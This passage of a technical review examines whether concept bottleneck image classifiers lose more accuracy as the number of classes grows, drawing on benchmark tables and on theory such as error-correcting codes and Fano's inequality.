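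|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 7 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| RESISC45 | 45 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| DTD | 47 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Food-101 | 101 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| UCF-101 | 101 | 2.3 | not given | 0.3 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 102 | 9.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Flower-102 | 102 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| CUB | 200 | 5.3 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
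| Rank correlation with class count | | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

None of these models loses more accuracy as the number of classes grows. The newest one has an average gap of 0.4 points, compared with 1.7 for LaBo, and most of its remaining gap is on skin lesions, satellite scenes and aircraft. Gong and colleagues suspect that general-purpose language models lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumors precisely, which would be a problem regardless of the number of classes.

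The correlation of −0.6 is borderline significant at the 5% level, but it depends heavily on the smallest and largest datasets, skin lesions and ImageNet, and weakens to −0.3 without them. The three models' results are not independent confirmation of the LaBo result, because they use the same test images and baseline. V2C-CBM's unlabeled images also came from ImageNet's training set, which may have helped it on ImageNet in particular.

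The gaps of Gong and colleagues' model may also be small because it uses at least 650 concepts to rebuild each image's features. With that many concepts, the rebuilt features may retain nearly everything in the originals, whether or not the phrases describe the image well.

### The same three datasets on other backbones

LaBo's ImageNet gap is close to zero only with ViT-L/14. *Discover-then-Name* includes results for LaBo and its own concept model on two weaker CLIP backbones. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests another concept model, MM-CBM, on four newer backbones. The table gives these models' gaps in points on the three datasets of objects and animals.

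| Concept model | Backbone | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | ImageNet (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| LaBo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| *Discover-then-Name* | CLIP ResNet-50 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| *Discover-then-Name* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| MM-CBM | EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
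| MM-CBM | SigLIP ViT-L/16 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| MM-CBM | SigLIP2 ViT-L/16 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| MM-CBM | DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |

With the ResNet-50, LaBo loses more accuracy at each step up in class count, as the claim about complex datasets predicts. A different team ran LaBo on ImageNet for the two weaker backbones, so less careful tuning might account for some of the 4.4-point gap. But the gap falls from 4.4 to 1.3 to −0.1 points as the backbone improves, which suggests that the near-zero gap on ViT-L/14 is partly due to the backbone.

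The concept model in *Discover-then-Name* gives the opposite result. Its gap is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100 with both backbones, and on Places365, which has 365 scene classes, the model matches the accuracy of its linear probe. This is better evidence than LaBo's in one respect, because the number of classes rises a hundredfold while the list of concepts stays the same.

The gap grows most clearly for MM-CBM, which loses almost no accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets and 1.3 to 1.5 points on ImageNet, whichever backbone it uses. Across all seven datasets in that comparison, which also include birds, pets, food and textures, the rank correlation between class count and gap ranges from 0.2 to 0.7, depending on the backbone. With seven datasets, even 0.7 is not significant at the 5% level. The correlation for LaBo was slightly negative, so the sign evidently depends on the choice of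 datasets and concept model.

CIFAR-10 has the smallest accuracy gap in most rows of the table, but the percentage increase in errors can again show the opposite pattern. With EVA-CLIP, MM-CBM makes 40% more errors than its baseline on CIFAR-10 and 10% more on ImageNet.

Training settings can also produce a difference between small and large tasks. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports that, with 2,048 concepts, a tenfold heavier sparsity penalty cut ImageNet accuracy to 48.6%, while a heavier penalty barely affected CIFAR-10. A researcher who chose the penalty on CIFAR-10 and used it everywhere could easily conclude that concept models fail on large tasks.

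### From 10 to 100 classes with a short list of concepts

The accuracy gap grows much more between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for the post-hoc concept bottleneck model than for any of the models above except Res-CBM. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou designed the model to turn an existing network into a concept model without retraining the backbone (*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2022).

Each concept is a direction in the backbone's feature space. The method finds the direction for "stripes" by training a linear classifier to separate the features of 50 images with stripes from those of 50 images without. The direction is the vector c perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, and an image with features f(x) gets the score f(x)·c / ‖c‖² for that concept. A sparse linear label predictor turns the scores into a class.

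If there are no labeled examples of stripes, CLIP's text embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as c. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. They looked up the parts, properties, materials and broader categories of every class, which for a cat gives concepts such as whiskers and sharp claws. This produced 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100, or about 21 per class and 5 per class. They also tried a list of 170 concepts with labeled example images, using the same list for both datasets.

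The next table sets these models beside two others that also use CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Concept model | Concepts per class, CIFAR-10 | Concepts per class, CIFAR-100 | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, labeled concepts | 17 | 1.7 | 18.3 | 26.9 |
| Post-hoc, CLIP concepts | 21 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 14.1 |
| Label-free | 13 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| LaBo | 50 | 50 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The post-hoc figures come from the paper's first version, which later papers still cite. In the final version, the gap grows less, from 5.5 to 10.1 points with CLIP concepts and from 11.1 to 18.1 with labeled concepts, but the increase is still considerable in both cases.

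Every row uses the same backbone, images and baseline, and LaBo's gap widens by only 0.1 points from 10 to 100 classes. So more classes don't necessarily widen the gap on these images. The gap grows most for the models whose concepts per class fall most. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly suggest that their list of concepts was not rich enough to separate CIFAR-100's finer classes.

Adding a second linear classifier that uses the backbone's features directly to correct the concept model's output can recover lost accuracy. With CLIP concepts, this reduces the gap to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. The hybrid is not strictly a concept bottleneck model, because its predictions no longer depend on the concepts alone. The improvement confirms that the features contained information that the concept scores had lost.

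The number of concepts per class can't be the whole explanation, because the post-hoc model loses only 1.6 points on CUB. CUB has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100 and 312 concepts, or 1.6 per class. The CIFAR-100 test with 170 labeled concepts had about the same ratio, but the loss was 26.9 points. The CUB concepts are details that experts use to identify bird species, and the backbone had already learned to tell these species apart. The 170 general concepts include things like snow, stripes and blurriness, which help little in distinguishing a maple from an oak.

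## How many concepts does it take, in theory, to tell many classes apart?

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 26.9 points with 170 general concepts, many more than are needed in principle to tell 100 classes apart. A yes-or-no concept splits the classes into two groups, and the next concept can split each group again, so K concepts give at most 2^K patterns of answers. Giving each of C classes its own pattern therefore takes at least log₂ C concepts, which rounds up to 4 for 10 classes, 8 for 200 and 10 for 1,000.

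Reaching the minimum requires concepts that split the classes very evenly, but random splits need only about two or three times as many. In *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026), Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues study flat cuts placed at random through the feature space, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. If the class centres are also random and the space has enough dimensions, about 2 log₂ C + log₂(1/δ) cuts give each of the C classes a different pattern with probability 1 − δ. With δ at 1%, this is about 13 cuts for 10 classes and 27 for 1,000.

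The backbone must supply enough features. With only two features, N straight cuts, one per concept, divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions, so 1,000 classes need at least 45 concepts instead of the 10 that are enough when there are more features. In *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) describe the same shortage when labels outnumber features. Three labels computed from two features, with no constant term, can form only six of the eight possible patterns.

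### Named concepts leave some classes close together

A different concept pattern for every class is enough only if the model reads every concept correctly. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) compares classification to sending a message over a noisy line. The message is the class, each yes-or-no test transmits one bit of the class's pattern, and the receiver picks the class whose pattern differs from the received bits in the fewest places. If any two patterns differ in at least d places, the receiver can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

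One of their examples describes the ten handwritten digits with six named concepts, such as "contains vertical line" and "contains closed curve". Six concepts allow 64 patterns, but the digits 4 and 5 differ only in "contains curve open to left", so misreading that concept turns one digit into the other. In the printed table, 0 and 8 share a pattern (a closed curve and nothing else), although the text describes all ten as distinct.

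Dietterich and Bakiri explain that meaningful concepts tend to have this weakness because people often add a concept just to separate two classes that the existing concepts don't distinguish. Those two classes then differ only in that concept. Their alternative code for the digits uses 15 tests. Any two digits differ in at least seven of them, so the code can correct three errors. But each test checks whether the digit belongs to a group such as "0, 4, 5, 8 or 9", which doesn't correspond to anything a person could look for in the image.

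Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, apply the same nearest-pattern rule to named properties. They describe a dog with five properties: it is furry, has a tail, can't breathe underwater, is carnivorous and isn't slow moving. A cat would get the same description. They conclude that the number of errors a class can tolerate depends on how close its neighbours are, so the same list of concepts can be enough to identify some classes but not others.

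### How class count and similarity add up

Suppose a model predicts each concept incorrectly with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and let the distance between two classes be the number of concepts on which they differ. Concepts on which the two classes agree don't affect the choice between them, so the model scores the wrong class higher only if it gets more than half of the differing concepts wrong. The probability of this is 0.10 at distance 1 and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 at distance 3, and it keeps falling quickly as the distance grows.

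Adding this probability over all rival classes gives the union bound, an upper limit on the total probability of error. The table assumes all rivals are at the same distance.

| Distance | Confusion with one rival | Sum, 10 classes | Sum, 100 classes | Sum, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | over 1 | over 1 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.25 | over 1 | over 1 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 0.08 | 0.85 | over 1 |
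| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Adding classes adds terms to the sum, and each term is larger when the classes are more similar. A single class at distance 1 adds 0.10, slightly more than the combined contribution of 99 classes at distance 9.

Adding classes takes fairly few extra concepts if the distance can grow. To keep the sum below 0.1, the distance must be 5 for 10 classes, 9 for 100 and 13 for 1,000, so it grows by about four for each tenfold increase in classes. Standard error-correcting codes reach these distances with 10 tests for 10 classes and fewer than 50 for 1,000. The Label-free model had 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, so it probably had enough concepts overall but too few on which similar classes differ.

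With the minimum number of concepts, by contrast, accuracy depends heavily on the number of classes. If 1,000 classes share 10 concepts, they use almost all of the 1,024 possible patterns, so nearly every misreading produces another class's pattern. The model is right only when it reads all ten concepts correctly, which happens 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. With 10 classes and four concepts, it is right at least 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time.

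Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, prove a more general version for tests that output probabilities. They bound the excess error, which is the error beyond that of an ideal classifier and a theoretical counterpart of the accuracy gap. Under conditions on the code and the class probabilities, it is at most (C − 1)e^(−κd), where d is the smallest distance and κ depends on the noise and on how clearly the most probable class leads. The excess error therefore approaches zero if κd grows faster than the logarithm of C − 1. But if the two most probable classes differ in only a few tests, the excess error has a positive lower bound, which doesn't change with the addition of other classes or of more tests on which the two agree.

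They also tested short and long codes on ImageNet, using features from a ResNet-50. The short code had only log₂ C tests. The long code tested, for every pair of classes, whether the image belonged to either one. The table gives each code's accuracy gap, in points, relative to a linear probe on the same features.

| Classes | Tests, short code | Gap, short code | Tests, long code | Gap, long code |
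|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 8.9 | 120 | 0.0 |
| 128 | 7 | 56.1 | 8,128 | −1.9 |
| 256 | 8 | 71.5 | 32,640 | −2.8 |

The gap grows much larger with the short code and disappears with the long one, on the same classes and features. These tests are arbitrary groupings of classes, not concepts, but they show that a bottleneck made of yes-or-no tests doesn't have to lose more accuracy as classes are added.

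Besides lacking redundancy, the short code seems to rely on tests that become less accurate as the number of classes grows. If the tests made independent errors, the code's accuracy would imply that each test was wrong on about 3% of images with 16 classes, 15% with 128 and 23% with 256. An arbitrary grouping of many classes is hard to learn, and Papageorgiou and colleagues show that a flat cut can usually separate two random halves of the classes only if there are at least about half as many features as classes. A named concept such as "striped wing" is probably easier to learn, because the classes it groups together share something visible.

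### Errors that occur together

All of these calculations are too optimistic when misreadings tend to coincide. Suppose two bird species differ in nine concepts, all describing the head. If the model misreads all nine together in 10% of photographs because the bird is facing away, it confuses the two species 10% of the time, as if they differed in only one concept. Dietterich and Bakiri warn that error-correcting codes fail unless the errors are somewhat independent.

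Kumoi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correlated error. An error that shifts every test equally, as a dim photograph might, is harmless if every class has the same number of "yes" answers, because it raises or lowers all class totals by the same amount. Named concepts rarely meet this condition exactly. An error tied to one class does more damage, because it affects every test whose answer for that class is "yes".

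In this model, class-level errors reduce the distance d to an effective distance d/(s + td/2), where s is the variance of each test's own error and t is the variance of the error tied to a class. With s = 0.6 and t = 0.2, a distance of 6 gives an effective distance of 5, and a distance of 24 gives only 8. However many tests are used, the effective distance stays below 2/t, which is 10 here.

An experiment on 8 to 12 classes from CIFAR-100 is consistent with this limit. Replacing one code with another that had 2.5 to 4.5 times the distance raised the error by 0.2 points. When Kumoi and colleagues estimated the correlations in a version of the experiment with known class probabilities, the average effective distance had grown by at most 4%. A longer list of concepts may not help for the same reason, if the model tends to mispredict the new concepts on the same images as the old ones.

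For real bird images, yes-or-no concept answers are a poor basis for choosing a species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* applied the nearest-pattern rule to the concept outputs of two models. The rule identified the right species for 45.1% of images with a model whose concept stage was trained first, and for 70.5% with a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. The embedding model's own predictions matched the rule's choice only 79.5% of the time, so its label predictor used information that the yes-or-no answers left out.

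### Graded scores on a circle

A concept bottleneck model normally passes graded scores to its label predictor, which removes the limit of 2^K patterns. Two scores are then enough for any number of classes. If the two scores are coordinates in a plane, the C classes can be placed at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, with the coordinates of each class's position as its two weights. An image whose scores match class k's position then gives class k a total of 1, its two neighbours cos(2π/C), and all other classes less.

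Every class can get the highest score, but its lead over the runner-up, called the margin, is 1 − cos(2π/C). This is 0.19 with 10 classes, 0.002 with 100 and 0.00002 with 1,000. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that, with two features, equal spacing keeps the worst-placed class as far as possible from the region spanned by the others. That distance is also 1 − cos(2π/C).

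The margin shrinks about a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in classes, but the tolerance to errors in the scores shrinks only tenfold. With 10 classes, an error has to move the point by at least 0.31 to change the prediction, and with 100 classes by 0.03. The tolerance falls more slowly because neighbouring classes have nearly the same weights, so an error in a score affects both totals almost equally. The small margin is still a problem for training, because the label predictor needs very large weights to give the right class a high probability, which a penalty on weight size discourages.

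Classes quickly become less crowded as scores are added. According to Jiang and colleagues, K scores can place K + 1 classes at equal distances from one another, and with up to 2K classes, each class can still be at distance 1 from the region spanned by the rest. So 500 scores can separate 1,000 classes better than two scores can separate ten. With more classes, the number of scores needed to keep a given separation grows only about as fast as the logarithm of C.

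These results assume that the model can place classes anywhere. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of restricting the placement by training a ResNet-18 with two features on cats, dogs, automobiles and trucks from CIFAR-10. Without restrictions, the network placed cats and dogs next to each other in all five runs. When the researchers fixed cats and dogs on opposite sides of the circle, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. Similar classes therefore tend to be neighbours, where the margin is smallest, and forcing them apart can make the features harder to learn. In a concept bottleneck model, the meanings of the concepts restrict the arrangement further.

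### Classes that can never win

A class with badly chosen weights can fail to get the highest total, whatever the image. Suppose the only concept is a size score from −1 to 1, and small, medium and large birds have weights of −1, 0 and 1. The medium bird's total is always 0, and at least one of the other two totals is always 0 or more, so the medium bird never has the highest total on its own. Adding a constant of 0.5 to the medium bird's total fixes this, because it is then the highest whenever the size score is between −0.5 and 0.5.

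Without such constants, a class can never have the highest total if its weights lie inside the region spanned by the other classes' weights, because its total is then a weighted average of the other classes' totals and can't exceed the largest of them. On the circle, no class's weights lie inside that region.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 language and translation models for classes that could never get the highest score. Each class is a word or part of a word, and the models choose among tens of thousands of them using a few hundred features. Only 13 models had such classes, most of which were rare or garbled pieces of text. For 10,000 classes with random weights, Grivas and colleagues expect no such classes once there are more than about 30 features.

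A concept layer with hundreds of scores is therefore unlikely to make any class impossible to predict, unless its weights are far from random. A sparse label predictor might, because it uses only a few scores per class, but a small margin between classes is the more likely problem.

### Fano's inequality and missing information

Whatever form the scores take, the label predictor can't recover information about the class that they don't contain. Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a version for equally likely classes which, measured in bits, reads

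P(error) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ C.

Here log₂ C is the initial uncertainty about the class, and I is the mutual information between the class and the concept scores, which is how much of that uncertainty the scores remove. With 1,000 classes, the initial uncertainty is about 10 bits. If the scores provide only 5 bits, at least 40% of predictions must be wrong. If they provide all 10, the right-hand side is negative, so the inequality allows perfect accuracy. The same is true for a million classes if the scores provide all 20 bits.

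Having many classes therefore does not by itself force any loss. The inequality can also be written as P(error) ≥ (m − 1)/log₂ C, where m is the number of missing bits, so for a given m, the lower bound on error falls as the number of classes grows. This bound applies to the error rate, not to the accuracy gap, because the backbone's features may lack the same information.

When the yes-or-no concepts above are misread 10% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits of information. Identifying 1,000 classes with no more than 10% error then requires at least 16 concepts, compared with 10 if the concepts are always read correctly. The error-correcting codes above need fewer than 50, so the minimum is between 16 and 50.

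However, Fano's inequality gives only a weak bound on the error from near-twins. Suppose 1,000 equally common classes form 500 pairs, and the two classes in each pair have identical concept scores. The scores lack only one bit of the information needed to identify the class, so this version of the inequality gives a minimum error of zero. But any label predictor has to guess between the two classes in a pair, so it is wrong half the time. The error is also 50% for ten classes in five such pairs.

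## What happens when few concepts must serve many classes?

In theory, a task with ten times as many classes needs more concepts, but far fewer than ten times as many. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of concepts from 4 to 512 while keeping the data and the backbone fixed, so their results offer a way to check this on real images.

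### Searching for a short list

Their method starts by asking GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class, which produces a large pool of candidate phrases. Trying every combination of K phrases would take far too long, so the method first trains K vectors together with a linear classifier to separate the classes. A penalty keeps the vectors close to the embeddings of real phrases. The method then replaces each vector with the phrase whose embedding is most similar, without using any phrase twice. CLIP's scores for the K phrases form the concept layer, and the label predictor uses all of them for every class.

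The search helps much more with birds than with everyday objects. With 32 concepts on CUB, the searched list reaches 60.3% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for a random selection from the same pool. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 66.3% and 64.3%. This is probably because almost any phrase about wheels or petals rules out most of CIFAR-100's classes, whereas a phrase such as "white throat" fits many bird species.

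The table gives accuracy in percent, with the accuracy gap in brackets. All results use CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the backbone.

| Concepts in total | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | CUB (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.3 (33.4) | 16.1 (63.2) | 13.0 (62.5) |
| 8 | 77.5 (16.2) | 34.8 (44.5) | 31.7 (43.8) |
| 16 | – | 52.2 (27.1) | 48.6 (26.9) |
| 20 | 88.0 (5.7) | – | – |
| 32 | – | 66.3 (13.0) | 60.3 (15.2) |
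| 64 | – | 73.3 (6.0) | 64.3 (11.2) |
| 200 | – | 77.3 (2.0) | 63.9 (11.6) |
| 400 | – | – | 64.1 (11.4) |
| 512 | 93.7 (0) | 77.6 (1.7) | 67.6 (7.9) |

The CIFAR-100 gaps use as their baseline the 79.30% that Yan and colleagues report for a classifier trained on the image features. They show the equivalent results for CIFAR-10 and CUB only in a graph, so the CUB gaps use the 75.5% that Yang and colleagues measured for a linear probe on the same backbone, with a somewhat different split of the data. The CIFAR-10 gaps use the 512-concept model as the baseline, which probably makes them one or two percentage points too small.

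With eight concepts, the accuracy gap is about 16 points for 10 classes and 44 points for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The gap is nearly the same on CUB, although CUB has twice as many classes and they are more alike. The gaps on the two datasets diverge only with more concepts. On CIFAR-100 the gap almost closes by 200 concepts, but on CUB it stays at about 11 points from 64 to 200 concepts.

More suitable concepts can reduce that remainder. LaBo reaches 71.8% on CUB with the same backbone and a much longer concept list, which leaves a gap of 3.7 points. A stronger backbone also narrows the gap, but only if the list is long enough. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, whose linear probe scores 84.5%, the gap falls from 15.2 to 9.5 points with 32 concepts but rises slightly, to 45.8 points, with eight.

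The same results give a rough estimate of how the number of concepts needed grows with the number of classes. Interpolation between the tested sizes suggests that a model needs about 15 concepts on CIFAR-10, 38 on CIFAR-100 and 28 on CUB to come within 10 points of its accuracy with 512 concepts. Going from 10 to 100 classes therefore requires about two and a half times as many concepts. The theoretical minimum number of yes-or-no concepts, log₂ C for C classes, grows at a similar rate, doubling over the same range.

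### One concept per class

With one concept per class, the task with the fewest classes loses the most accuracy. Compared with their 512-concept versions, the models of Yan and colleagues lose 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 (10 concepts), 2.4 on CIFAR-100 (100 concepts) and 3.8 on CUB (200 concepts). When Yan and colleagues ran LaBo with two concepts per class instead of one, accuracy rose by 6.7 points on CIFAR-10, but by less than 2 points on CIFAR-100 and CUB.

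Yang and colleagues tested a wider range, from one to fifty concepts per class, and averaged the results over their eleven datasets. The linear probe averages 87.38% when it trains on all the images.

| Concepts per class | Accuracy, all images | Gap, all images | Gap, 16 images per class | Gap, 1 image per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.95 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 83.83 | 3.6 | 5.9 | −0.9 |
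| 10 | 84.66 | 2.7 | 4.1 | −6.3 |
| 25 | 85.26 | 2.1 | 2.5 | −10.0 |
| 50 | 85.71 | 1.7 | 2.4 | −11.3 |

Increasing the number of concepts per class from one to five removes more than half the accuracy gap, while increasing it from five to 50 recovers only about 2 more points. Longer concept lists help more when images are scarce, probably because the extra concepts add information about the classes that a single photograph lacks.

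These averages can't show which datasets lose the most accuracy when the concept list is short. One concept per class means 7 concepts for the skin lesion dataset and 1,000 for ImageNet, so the same setting is much more restrictive for skin lesions.

### A short list and a short explanation

A model with few concepts can still be hard to follow. If it has 32 concepts and a dense label predictor, a person has to consider all 32 to understand the score for one class. A model with thousands of concepts can be easier to follow if each class uses only five of them.

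Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts per class (NEC). In a dense model every weight is non-zero, so NEC equals K, the total number of concepts. A sparse model with an NEC of 5 can have up to 5,000 non-zero weights across ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and each could belong to a different concept.

The two ways of reaching five effective concepts give very different accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues compared the method of Yan and colleagues, limited to five concepts in total, with their own model, VLG-CBM, which uses an average of five per class. Both models used CLIP's ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent.

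| Dataset | Classes | Five concepts in total | Five concepts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 53.7 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
| CUB | 200 | 3.6 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3.8 | 59.7 |

The model with five concepts in total has to use the same five phrases to explain its prediction for every bird. In Srivastava and colleagues' examples, these include "bright yellow, green and blue plumage" and a tail "shorter than other pelican species".

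Showing only the five largest contributions of a model that uses more concepts doesn't solve the problem, because the smaller contributions left out can decide many of the predictions. Srivastava and colleagues took trained models for CUB and kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the Label-free model's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of those from Yan and colleagues' method.

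### Five concepts per class

To build VLG-CBM, Srivastava and colleagues ask a language model for concepts that describe each class. An object detector then searches each training image for the concepts listed for that image's class, and the method drops any concept that the detector never finds. The detections serve as labels for training the concept layer. To reach exactly five effective concepts per class, the method starts with a heavy penalty on the label predictor's weights and gradually relaxes it. It keeps the version closest to the target and deletes the smallest weights to remove any surplus.

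The next table compares VLG-CBM and the Label-free model at this limit. The baselines are the unconstrained models from Oikarinen and colleagues' original Label-free experiment, with the same mix of backbones.

| Dataset | Classes | Baseline | VLG-CBM | Gap, VLG-CBM | Gap, Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.80 | 88.55 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.10 | 65.73 | 4.4 | 13.6 |
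| CUB | 200 | 76.70 | 75.79 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
| Places365 | 365 | 48.56 | 41.84 | 6.7 | about 11 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.13 | 73.15 | 3.0 | 15.8 |

The Label-free figure for Places365 is an estimate from the smallest lead over earlier models that Srivastava and colleagues report, 4.27 points.

With 25 to 35 effective concepts per class, the Label-free model's accuracy gaps were between 2.4 and 5.0 points. Cutting the number to five widened the gap by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 9 on CIFAR-100, 12 on ImageNet and 21 on CUB. The increase was much larger on the tasks with more classes, although it didn't follow the number of classes exactly.

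The backbone changes between datasets, which complicates this comparison, but Srivastava and colleagues also ran the models with CLIP's ResNet-50 on every dataset. They report accuracy at five effective concepts per class and average accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30. The difference between the two, given in points in the table, shows how much accuracy a model loses at the tightest limit and requires no baseline.

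| Concept model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-CBM | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Label-free | 1.4 | 5.7 | 21.4 | 9.4 |
| LaBo with a sparse label predictor | 3.4 | 10.4 | 17.3 | 21.3 |

For all three models, the accuracy loss grows from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and again to ImageNet. This trend is more consistent than any in the comparisons without a tight limit on concepts, where the gap often shrank on ImageNet. But two of the three models lose even more on CUB, which has a fifth as many classes as ImageNet, possibly because its classes are more alike. Five concepts, though probably enough to tell a pineapple from a modem, may not be enough to tell one sparrow species from several others.

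### How much of VLG-CBM's accuracy comes from its concepts?

VLG-CBM's small gap on CUB is weak evidence that five named concepts are enough. The detector searches each image only for concepts written for the correct class, so a concept is labelled present only in images of the classes it was written for. This makes learning the concept almost the same as learning the class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that VLG-CBM stays close to the baseline on CUB with one or two concepts per prediction, even with random words as concepts. When they searched every image for every concept, accuracy with five concepts fell to 69.1%, a gap of 7.6 points.

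De Santis and colleagues also built a model that avoids concept labels tied to classes. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring patterns in the backbone's features, and GPT-4.1 names the concept each pattern represents from example images. For each concept, GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images from many classes as showing the concept or not, and these labels are used to train the concept layer.

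They object to NEC because the same NEC limit allows far fewer concepts in total when there are few classes. With three classes, a limit of five allows the model at most 15 concepts. That can be too few even if each image needs only a handful, because images within a class may differ greatly. For example, ImageNet has peeled pineapples and pineapples growing in a field in the same class.

Their alternative, the number of contributing concepts, is based on individual predictions. For each image and class, they multiply every concept score by its weight, take the absolute values of the products, and count how many of the largest make up 95% of their sum. They then average this count over all images and classes. A class can therefore have many non-zero weights and still have a low count, as long as a few concepts dominate each prediction.

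The next table shows their model's accuracy gap under both limits and the number of concepts it uses when the limit applies to weights. ISIC2018 is a collection of skin lesion images.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts in use | Gap, five non-zero weights per class | Gap, five contributing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2018 | 7 | 29 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| CUB | 200 | 253 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,343 | 4.9 | 4.0 |

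ISIC2018, the task with the fewest classes, has the largest accuracy gap under both limits. Skin lesions may be harder to describe, but comparing the two limits holds the dataset fixed. Counting contributions instead of weights recovers 3.4 points on ISIC2018 and only about 1 point on the other two datasets, so a limit on weights per class seems to reduce accuracy more on tasks with few classes. *AnyBottle* automatically chooses the number of concepts for each dataset instead of applying the same limit to all of them.

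### From five concepts to a hundred

In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) measured accuracy with five different numbers of active concepts, from 5 to 100. Their model, HypCBM, uses a backbone that places images and phrases in hyperbolic space, a curved space where room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. This suits hierarchies because general concepts such as "animal" lie near the centre, while the more numerous specific ones, such as "dog", lie further out, where there is more room.

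Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre and is wider for more general concepts. HypCBM gives an image the score

a = max(0, η − φ/ω),

where φ is the angle between the image and the concept's axis, ω is half the cone's opening angle and η sets how strict the test is. An image well inside the cone gets a high score, and an image too far outside gets exactly zero. Most concepts are therefore inactive for any one image, before a sparse label predictor reduces the number further.

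The table gives HypCBM's gap in points relative to a linear probe on the same backbone. SUN397 is a dataset of 397 kinds of scene.

| Concept budget | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CUB (200) | SUN397 (397) | ImageNet (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | 45.2 | 26.6 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 21.9 | 37.9 | 17.6 | 30.8 |
| 20 | 15.4 | 32.9 | 10.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 | 6.6 | 21.9 | 6.0 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 15.1 | 4.6 | 8.6 |
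| Best result at any budget | 4.1 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

With a budget of five concepts, the gap is 15.5 points larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, about five times the 3.2-point difference at each model's best budget. However, SUN397 has almost four times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but a smaller gap at nearly every budget, and CUB has the largest gap at every budget above five.

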